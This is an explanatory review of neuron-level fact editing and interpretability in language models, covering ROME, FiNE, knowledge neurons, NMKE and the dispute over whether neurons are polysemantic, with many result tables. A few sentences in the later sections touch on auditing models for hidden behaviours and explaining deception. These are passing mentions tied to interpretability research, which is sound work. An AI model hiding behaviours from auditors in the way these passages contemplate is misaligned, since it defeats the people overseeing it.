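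Targeting sense-selective neurons improved weight edits only slightly. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted ROME to these neurons, its selectivity between meanings rose from 0.519 to 0.540, compared with 0.512 when they restricted it to sense-blind neurons. The improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$), but it would hardly matter to someone using the edited model.

SAE features have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the features active on these ambiguous words didn't distinguish the two meanings, and in GPT-2 a dictionary four times as large made little difference. One feature responded about equally to both meanings of 232 different words.

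The formula contains only the keys, so the cause of their overlap doesn't change how much of a given edit leaks. The cause does affect which tests are useful. If much of the overlap comes from shared words, locality prompts should include subjects that share a word or an ending with the edited subject, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

### Output vectors that promote several concepts

A neuron could fire only for the intended concept and still be a poor target, because its output may affect other concepts. Suppose a neuron fires only on text about the Olympic host city, but its output vector makes both "Tokyo" and "Japan" more likely. Ablating it to remove "Tokyo" would also make "Japan" less likely, even where "Japan" may be the correct answer. Adding a new vector has a similar problem, since a vector that makes "Los Angeles" more likely will probably do the same for other Californian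 cities.

The overlap that matters here is between the directions that components write, not between keys. Gong and colleagues measured its effect using pairs of SAE features with unrelated descriptions. They steered the model along one feature and found that tokens typical of the second became more likely. The effect grew with the cosine between the two features' directions. Gong and colleagues recorded the best result over a range of steering strengths, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be rather than its typical size. Strong overlap is also uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5 percent of feature pairs had a cosine below 0.1.

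Some of these pairs may be more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for a connection in each of 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs, and at least one model found a connection in 27.7 percent of them. In one case, a feature for playing cards overlapped with a feature for economics paper authors, apparently because one author is named Card.

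Ordinary locality prompts can miss this kind of damage because their correct continuations rarely include the token that the edit promotes or suppresses. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for it by testing the edited model on other contexts where that token is the correct continuation.

### Edits that ignore the relation

An edit can affect other questions about the same subject at full strength. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, and a GPT-style model processes each token using only the text up to that point. The prompts "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" and "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" are identical through "Messi", so they have the same key. The fraction $p$ is therefore exactly 1 for any choice of $C$.

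If the relation comes before the subject, as in "The native language of Lionel Messi is", the keys can differ between relations. But ROME averages its key over 50 short random openings so that the edit works in any context, which also makes the key less sensitive to the relation.

Whether the edit changes only the intended relation therefore depends on the vector it adds. Meng and colleagues use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new object, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Lionel Messi is a". Ideally, later layers would use the new information only when the prompt is about Messi's native language.

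An edit can change unrelated concepts because the model often uses the edited component for other questions as well. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) used ROME to change Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, and the model then named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona. The paper added questions about other relations of the edited subject to CounterFact and counted how often the original answer stayed more probable than the one introduced by the edit. It also tried moving the edit to the last token of the prompt, in a later layer, where the key (the activation that triggers the edit) reflects both the subject and the relation. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

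| Model | Other relations, ROME | Other relations, moved edit | Other subjects, unedited | Other subjects, ROME | Other subjects, moved edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41.1 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-J | 48.5 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 79.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.6 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.3 |

The unedited models score 100 on other relations, because the test treats their own answers as correct. ROME lowered that score by about half but hardly affected other subjects. Moving the edit had roughly the opposite effect, since prompts that ask the same question about different people have similar keys at the last token. The moved edit included an extra term to protect other subjects, and without it the GPT-J score for other subjects fell to 23.7. Moving the edit also lowered its success on paraphrases, from 99.0 to 74.2 percent on GPT-J.

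Repeated edits to the same subject can also interfere with each other because they share a key. The matrix can give only one output for each key, so a second edit has to either preserve the information from the first or overwrite it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) studies this case by editing several relations of one subject together.

Some changes to other relations are correct. If an edit gives a person a different mother, for example, that person's aunts and uncles should change too. Cohen and colleagues therefore list by hand which relations depend on which.

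### What later layers do with a leak

The fraction $p$ describes a change in the output of one layer. To see whether this changes an answer, let $m$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of its closest rival on an unrelated prompt, and let $g$ be the gradient of $m$ with respect to the edited layer's output. For a small leak,

$$\Delta m \approx p\,(g \cdot v)$$

The model's answer changes if this pushes $m$ below zero. A 10 percent leak can therefore change an answer that was only slightly ahead, while a 30 percent leak can leave one that was further ahead unchanged.

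The added vector is also likely to have an unusually strong effect. ROME optimises $v_*$ through all the later layers to change the model's answer, so even a small part of it may have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length. Attention can increase the effect further, because attention weights depend exponentially on attention scores. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), edits by ROME and MEMIT work mainly by making later layers attend too strongly to the edited subject.

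Gong and colleagues' steering experiments also suggest that direction matters. Steering along gradients computed from a feature's typical tokens had effects about ten times as large as steering along the feature itself. With the gradients, the amount of overlap between the features also made much less difference.

Later layers can also weaken a change. Steering along features had much less effect in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M, and Gong and colleagues first suspected that the extra layers were damping it. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 2B is even deeper and showed a larger effect than GPT-2 Small on the same measure. Measuring the change on unrelated prompts just after the edited layer and again at the model's output would show how much of the damage comes from overlapping keys and how much from later layers.

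## How many concepts does a single neuron carry?

If most neurons serve many unrelated concepts, editing a single neuron will nearly always have off-target effects. Interpretability researchers have generally believed that most neurons do, but several studies from late 2026 dispute this.

The best-known example of a neuron that carries several concepts comes from an image model, where one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, cats and cars share no underlying feature that would explain this, as far as anyone can tell. Superposition seemed to be the reason, and in that case, which concepts share a neuron would be mostly arbitrary. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to features learned by sparse autoencoders. Many researchers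 still hold this view. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, and a review from November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives a similar account.

### One main job for each sign

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people can understand most neurons in modern language models directly. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit first used to argue for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

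A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. For a neuron in a gated MLP, with input vectors $g$ and $u$, the activation is

$$a(x) = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is smooth, close to zero for very negative inputs, and never below about −0.28. When $g \cdot x$ is well above zero, the gate is open and the activation has the same sign as $u \cdot x$. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream if the activation is positive and subtracts it if the activation is negative.

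One of the neurons that Avrahamy and colleagues describe reaches an activation of 2.76 on code with comparison and minus operators, where it promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its activation is −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817". Someone who ignored the sign of the activation would probably call this neuron polysemantic.

Separating the signs makes the neuron easier to describe, but a weight edit to its output vector still changes its output for both positive and negative activations. Suppose an editor adds a vector $d$ to the output vector to change what the model does with the code. This adds $2.76d$ to the neuron's output on the code and $-4.53d$ on the sentence about 1817, so the unrelated sentence gets a change 1.6 times as large in the opposite direction. Steering can avoid this by changing the activation only when it is positive.

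Cammarata says the 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool listed several unrelated jobs for it, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic.

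Such a history explains why two things share a neuron, but it doesn't make them easier to edit separately. An editor who ablates the "diy" neuron may want to change how the model handles "do it yourself", but the edit might also affect other words containing "iy", which the editor probably doesn't want.

The estimate is far above earlier ones. A 2023 OpenAI project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits newer models and better tools for the difference. But the two projects used different criteria, so the gap doesn't measure how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

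Cammarata's more direct evidence against superposition comes from image models. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the model used in much of the early research, hardly any neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were correct, neurons in the smaller versions would combine unrelated concepts. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Editing that neuron to change one kind of car would also affect the others, even though the neuron is easy to interpret.

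### Strong and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. At each token, the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent. That increase would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 8.5.

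Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain, therefore have little effect on the unedited model.

This result is more reassuring for ablation than for edits that rewrite output vectors. Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations from models with unedited output vectors. If an editor adds a large new vector to a neuron's output vector, the neuron also adds a small multiple of that new vector wherever it is weakly active, which is on most tokens. Whether this changes an answer depends on the vector, so the experiment would need to be repeated on edited models.

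Tigges and colleagues also counted each neuron's roles. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

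*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also sorts a neuron's activations into modes, but groups them by the meaning of the text and describes polysemanticity as widespread. The dispute is therefore partly about how to count modes. If two texts on different topics activate a neuron through the same circuit, grouping by circuit gives one mode and grouping by topic gives two. The count by topic is more useful for anticipating an edit's side effects, because changing the neuron affects both texts however they are grouped.

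AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the neuron's topic, while an editor mostly needs to know whether the neuron fires on passages that do. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones reversed 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron that this method could possibly reverse.

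The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. People editing a model could use the same technique to look for prompts where an edit does unusual damage, instead of relying on a fixed locality benchmark.

### The neuron that adds "John"

Most earlier work judged neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that finds a vector inside the model for each token in its vocabulary.

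One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model toward "John" both on a prompt about a password cracker and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The password cracker is called John the Ripper, and tradition attributes the Gospel to John. The topics are otherwise unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't explain what connects them.

This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Someone who looked only at the tokens that the output vector promotes would probably miss "John".

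Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Edits can have off-target effects when a neuron's output vector promotes several concepts, or when the neuron fires on several kinds of text, and this result addresses only the first cause. It also excludes related concepts, so a neuron that promotes both "Tokyo" and "Japan" presumably wouldn't be counted.

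They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. That may help explain why ROME could install new facts at so many layers of GPT-J.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers describe facts as distributed across neurons but still readable. This is useful for understanding how the model recalls a fact but less useful for editing it, because neurons for related concepts probably also contribute to related facts, which the edit should leave alone.

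### Detecting and steering with neurons

The follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

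When used as steering vectors, the neurons' output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Nobody optimised them for this task, so the result is good evidence that output vectors correspond to things people want to control. But steering differs from editing the neuron, because a steering vector can act on any text, including text on which the neuron would never have fired. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how selectively a neuron fires. An output vector could be an excellent steering vector even if its neuron fires on thousands of unrelated topics.

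The same direction can also have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated task.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties, so the experiments show that such vectors exist, not that neurons' output vectors usually behave this way. Hewitt rejects the idea that trained vectors are less natural than other kinds, and argues that people should expect a model to respond to any intervention in complex ways. For neurons, the practical lesson is to test at the strength one plans to use, because a label based on a neuron's normal activations may no longer fit when someone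 multiplies them by 20.

### More neurons per token in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed reply to Goodfire. Its researchers pointed out that all the sparsity figures in Tigges and colleagues' paper came from a single model, so they repeated the test on 23 open models. For each model, they measured how many neurons it had to keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The table covers the dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

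| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, for example from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. The number needed still rose because the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell. Part of this increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise in loss allows them less absolute error.

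These numbers don't measure how many concepts each neuron carries, since a model could need 286,000 neurons at a token even if each had a single clear function. They matter for editing because the ideal target is a neuron that is nearly inactive except on the fact to be changed. If a model needs 21.5 percent of its neurons at each token, the average neuron is needed on about one token in five, which is far from that ideal. The average could be misleading, since some neurons may be active almost everywhere and others very rarely. Losing any one of them might also make little difference.

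The Goodfire figure of 7.8 percent also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model had to keep 12 percent to stay within the same limit.

They also object that the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will respond to a narrow range of tokens partly because they never receive any others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router. They haven't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues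 used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

For someone editing a mixture-of-experts model, it makes little difference whether the selectivity comes from the neuron or the router, because a neuron that never runs on a text can't directly change the model's output there. The objection matters more for dense models, which have no router to keep unrelated text away from a neuron, so results from expert neurons may not carry over to them. Cammarata reports that the two kinds of model look roughly similar, but inneratom-ai has not yet published the labelling study it plans to use to test the 90 percent estimate.

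### Unusual texts and complex behaviour

The number of concepts a neuron seems to carry also depends on the texts that researchers run through the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder kinds, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that carries one concept on ordinary web text might carry another on these inputs. An edit that passed its locality tests could then have off-target effects in the situations where developers most want the model to be reliable.

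The same post proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" after a question about the fourth Gospel tells us little more than the question itself. Explaining why a model deceives someone would require knowing how a great many neurons and attention heads work together, which descriptions of single neurons don't yet provide. The strongest evidence to the contrary is Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

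Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole models by breaking them into components. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. Lindsey's stated reasons mostly concern the urgency of safety work, so the change is not much evidence about whether neurons are readable.

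### Clean neurons in a crowded residual stream

Neurons could be free of superposition even if it is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

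An edit to a clean neuron could therefore still disturb later components that read an overlapping direction. Turner and colleagues describe a related problem. Two components that are never active together on normal text can still be strongly connected, because everything passes through the same narrow stream. The connection has no effect while either component is inactive, but if an edit activates one of them in a new context, the connection may start to have an effect that nobody could have observed before the edit.

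An editor also has to consider every input on which a neuron is active, however clean its contribution is on each one. Ablating the "John" neuron to make a model forget who wrote the fourth Gospel would also weaken the model's ability to name the password cracker John the Ripper. Rewriting the neuron's output vector to promote "Peter" would push the model towards "Peter" in both places. Other neurons might keep the answer about the password cracker correct, but the edit would still make that answer less likely.

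Whether a clean neuron is a good target therefore depends on what the editor wants to change. This neuron is a sensible choice for making a model say "John" less often in general, but a poor one for changing one fact about one John. The neuron that scored highest for Pooja Hegde's Indian citizenship has the same drawback.

Editing more neurons doesn't necessarily solve this, even if the group together identifies the fact. Suppose that recalling a fact depends on ten neurons, each strongly active on 2 percent of other tokens, independently of the rest. The ten would almost never all be active together except on that fact. But ablating them changes the residual stream wherever at least one is active, which is about 18 percent of tokens ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). With 50 neurons it would be about 64 percent. Most of the affected tokens would lose only one neuron's contribution, so the number of changed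 answers would depend on how much the model relied on that neuron for each token.

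## How precise are factual edits confined to a few neurons?

The best method for editing facts through a few neurons disturbs a subject's other attributes far less often than ROME does, even though the edit affects every text on which those neurons are active. Editing randomly chosen neurons does almost as well by that measure, so most of the precision may come from changing very little of the model rather than from the choice of neurons.

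### Knowledge neurons

The earliest attempt used the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT, about four per fact. To replace a fact, they first set aside any neuron that appeared for 10 percent or more of the facts with the same relation. They then changed the output vector of each remaining neuron:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the model's embeddings of the old and new answers, the vectors that represent those words at the input. The edit involves no training.

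The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases. In roughly another 14 percent, the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Making the same change to an equal number of random neurons never produced the new answer. Most knowledge neurons are in BERT's top layers, though, so random neurons from those layers might have been a stricter comparison.

Knowledge neurons seem to be tied to relations as much as to single facts. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each. For places of birth, this roughly doubled the model's perplexity on prompts about that relation (from 1,450 to 2,996) and raised it by only 1.1 percent on other relations.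 Erasing work locations was less precise, raising perplexity by 141 percent on that relation and 10 percent on the others.

The method did not work well on larger models. When Pan and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B, edit success was 21.3 percent, below the unedited model's 27.0 percent. The unedited model probably scores above zero because the scoring gives credit for each matching token. The method kept 73.7 percent of the subject's other attributes, a much better locality score than ROME's, but an edit that changed nothing would have kept all of them.

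The method may have failed because it chose the wrong neurons, or because it writes a fixed word embedding into them, and that vector may not have the right effect in the middle of a different model.

### Word patterns or facts?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that these neurons store facts. They applied the same selector to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" must agree with "horses". In BERT, the selector picked one neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. It picked another for 93 percent of the pairings with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that". By the usual standards, the selector had located grammatical number in two neurons.

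Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular ones more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often before plural nouns but isn't a plural word, since one can write "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. Editing the neurons reversed the model's choice between the grammatical and the ungrammatical word in at most 5.2 percent of cases.

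This undermines the common inference that a neuron stores a fact if zeroing it lowers the probability of the right word. The neuron may be only a minor influence on an output determined by the rest of the model. But this doesn't prove that facts are stored elsewhere, because a model's knowledge of Canada's capital might itself consist of such patterns.

Niu and colleagues found similar limits in ROME, which changes a whole layer. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The Ottawa test may be too strict, since a model could store the two directions of a fact separately. The toothache result is stronger evidence of a limit, because an edit that depends on the exact word has changed how the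 model responds to that word more than what it believes about dentists.

### FiNE

Pan and colleagues developed FiNE (fine-grained neuron-level knowledge editing). They use their direct-contribution score to pick about 20 neurons per fact, none in the last three layers, and add a learned vector $z_i$ to each neuron's output vector.

Training adjusts all the $z_i$ together to minimise a sum of three terms. With $q$ for the prompt, $o^*$ for the new answer, and $M$ and $M'$ for the model before and after the edit, the sum is

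$$-\log P_{M'}(o^* \mid q) \;+\; \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{M'} \,\|\, P_M\big) \;-\; \beta \log\big(1 - P_{M'}(o^* \mid q, o^*)\big)$$

The first term makes the new answer more likely. The KL divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions. Here it penalises differences between the two models' predictions at every token of the prompt before the last, so that the edit doesn't change how the model continues "The next host city of". The last term penalises repetition, such as writing "Los Angeles" again straight after "Los Angeles". Pan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 10, and train for at most 50 steps, stopping earlier if the new answer's probability reaches 0.9.

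An edit to Llama 2 7B takes about two seconds and changes about 97,000 weights on average, compared with 45 million for ROME and 230 million for MEMIT. The next table gives results for Llama 2 7B on KnowEdit's counterfactual facts, in percent except for fluency. "Aliases" is how often the model gives the new answer when the question uses another name for the subject, and "consequences" is how often it gets right the facts that follow logically from the edit.

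| Method | Edit success | Aliases | Consequences | Subject's other attributes kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.1 | – | 583.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 21.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 73.7 | 561.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 49.1 | 577.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 25.2 | 45.0 | 561.9 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 28.8 | 92.6 | 542.3 |

FiNE has a large lead on the subject's other attributes and a clear one on aliases. The lead on attributes also holds for newer models. In *FiNE*, an extended version of the work, Yang, Pan and colleagues report that the method kept 96.5 percent of the other attributes in Qwen3 14B, compared with 49.3 percent for ROME and 55.1 percent for AlphaEdit, which protects chosen keys by projection.

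In one example, Pan and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B to change the occupation of Jean Smart, an American actor born in Seattle, from voice actor to cello teacher. ROME, MEMIT and FiNE all succeeded. When asked where Smart was born, the model edited with ROME answered Hradec Králové in the Czech Republic, and the one edited with MEMIT answered Sárvár in Hungary. The model edited with FiNE still answered Seattle. It also still gave Smart's citizenship as American, while the ROME model gave it as Czech.

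Both wrong birthplaces would suit a Central European music teacher, though neither repeats the new occupation. The vector that ROME and MEMIT add may also carry the model's other associations with cello teachers. Another example from Pan and colleagues fits this idea. After they used ROME to make Galician the official language of the Soviet Union, the model gave the Soviet capital as A Coruña, a city in Galicia. With FiNE, it still answered Moscow. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the scores but add little evidence.

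The 92.6 percent also doesn't measure the errors that FiNE seems most likely to cause. For example, rewriting the top neuron for Pooja Hegde's Indian citizenship could change the model's answers about the citizenship of other Indians, but KnowEdit has almost no locality prompts about other subjects.

### Portability against locality

FiNE hardly improves the model's answers about what follows from an edited fact. It scores 28.8 percent on logical consequences, less than three points above the unedited model. Putting the new fact in the prompt with some worked examples scored 70.2 percent. So the model can often work out the consequences when the fact is in the prompt, but editing about 20 neurons doesn't lead it to do so.

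Fluency also falls, from 583 to 542, meaning the edited model repeats itself more. Leaving the last three layers unedited provides most of the protection against worse repetition. When Pan and colleagues allowed edits to those layers, fluency fell to 408, and the share of other attributes kept fell from 92.6 to 75.5 percent. Removing the penalties on drift and repetition made much less difference, as long as the last layers remained unedited.

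Pan and colleagues also varied the number of neurons per answer token from 1 to 20. With more neurons, portability generally improved and locality fell slightly. Some trade-off like this is hard to avoid, because an edit has to work on text that differs from the training prompt, such as a question that calls the Olympics "the Summer Games". Making the edit less sensitive to wording may also make it change answers that should stay the same.

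The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. When FiNE edited only neurons in layer 25 of Llama 2, it kept 95.4 percent of other attributes and scored 85.8 on aliases. With no restriction to one layer, it kept 92.6 percent and scored 89.8. But the two scores don't always move in opposite directions, since layer 5 was worse than layer 25 on both (80.2 and 73.7). FiNE also beats ROME on both, so a better method can improve locality without giving up portability.

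### Choosing well or changing little?

FiNE differs from ROME in which neurons it changes and how many. To test whether the choice of neurons matters, Pan and colleagues replaced the selected neurons with random ones and trained the added vectors in the same way. In the table, "Other answers kept" measures whether an edit preserves the existing answers for relations that can have several correct ones, such as siblings.

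| Model | Neurons | Edit success | Aliases | Other attributes kept | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 54.2 |
| GPT-J | Random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 65.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 54.7 |

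On Llama 2, edits to random neurons almost always succeeded and preserved 89.4 percent of the subject's other attributes. That is 40.3 points more than ROME preserved, while FiNE, which selects the neurons it edits, beat ROME by 43.5 points. Selection therefore added only 3.2 points, far less than the 17 points gained by leaving the last three layers unedited. On GPT-J, selection didn't help preserve other attributes at all.

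The small number of neurons may not explain all 40 points, because the two methods differ in other ways. ROME's edit depends mainly on the subject, while FiNE trains on the whole prompt. The choice of layer isn't the main reason for the gap. When Pan and colleagues confined FiNE to layer 5, where ROME edits Llama 2, it still kept 80.2 percent of other attributes against ROME's 49.1, with almost the same score on aliases. Applying FiNE's training to every neuron in that layer would show how much of the remaining gap comes from changing so few neurons.

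Selection matters more for portability. It raised the score on aliases by 11 to 30 points, and on GPT-J it also raised edit success by 14 points. Part of this gain could again come from depth, since the selected neurons are mostly in higher layers. In Llama 2, selected neurons from layer 5 alone did no better on aliases than the random ones (73.7 against 73.9), while selected neurons from layer 20 scored 87.3. Comparing selected neurons with random ones from the same layers would separate the effect of selection from that of depth.

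Random neurons can work because training makes up for a bad choice. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 on the edited prompt can have the same effect as one with an activation of 2 if its added vector is 20 times as long. But some other text may activate the random neuron at 2, and that text would get 20 times the intended change. KnowEdit's locality prompts could easily include no such text. A better test of how much selecting neurons helps would be to run ordinary text through both edited models and look for the passages where predictions changed most.

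The comparison with knowledge neurons supports the same conclusion. In Llama 2, writing a fixed embedding into carefully located neurons gave 21.3 percent edit success, while writing trained vectors into random neurons gave 98.9 percent. FiNE also edits more neurons per fact, but the gap is so large that the vector written probably matters more than which neurons are edited.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports a compatible result from ordinary fine-tuning. In three models, training nearly any module in any layer gave almost perfect edit success. Training a single MLP matrix preserved the model's general abilities better than training larger parts, but the edits generalised less well.

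### Thousands of edits in a row

Maintaining a model would require correcting many facts over time, and small side effects add up. Pan and colleagues made between 100 and 800 edits to GPT-J at once. ROME performed badly at 100 edits and soon stopped working as the number increased. FiNE still worked, though less well than with single edits. It roughly matched MEMIT on several measures, even though MEMIT was designed for mass editing.

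Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, present a method for longer sequences called NMKE (neuron-specific masked knowledge editing). It calculates an AlphaEdit update for the output weights of five layers and then uses a mask to cancel the update for some neurons. NMKE makes a new mask for each edit:

1. Score every neuron in these layers by how much its output raises the log-probability of the answer, on each of the prompts for the edit.
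2. Rank the neurons by the number of prompts on which they score above zero. Liu and colleagues call the top ones "knowledge-general".
3. Rank them again by their highest score on any one prompt. The top ones are "knowledge-specific".
4. Decide what share of each ranking to keep, and update a neuron's output vector only if it makes the cut in at least one of them.

The share depends on how evenly the scores are spread. For the specific neurons, let $s_i$ be neuron $i$'s highest score, $q_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$ its part of the total, and $d$ the number of neurons in the layer. NMKE keeps the share

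$$\rho = a H + b, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i \log q_i$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. $H$ is the entropy of the scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a handful of neurons have nearly all the total score, $H$ is low and the mask lets fewer neurons through. The general neurons get a similar rule.

Even so, NMKE changes between about 6,100 and 7,300 neurons in each of the five layers it edits in Llama 3 8B, or 42 to 51 percent of each layer. That is over a thousand times as many neurons as FiNE changes, so NMKE's results show the benefit of leaving about half of each layer unchanged, not of editing only a few neurons.

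That benefit can be large. The table compares NMKE with unmasked AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B Instruct after successive edits from the ZsRE question set.

| Edits made | Edit success, AlphaEdit | Edit success, NMKE | Locality, AlphaEdit | Locality, NMKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
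| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

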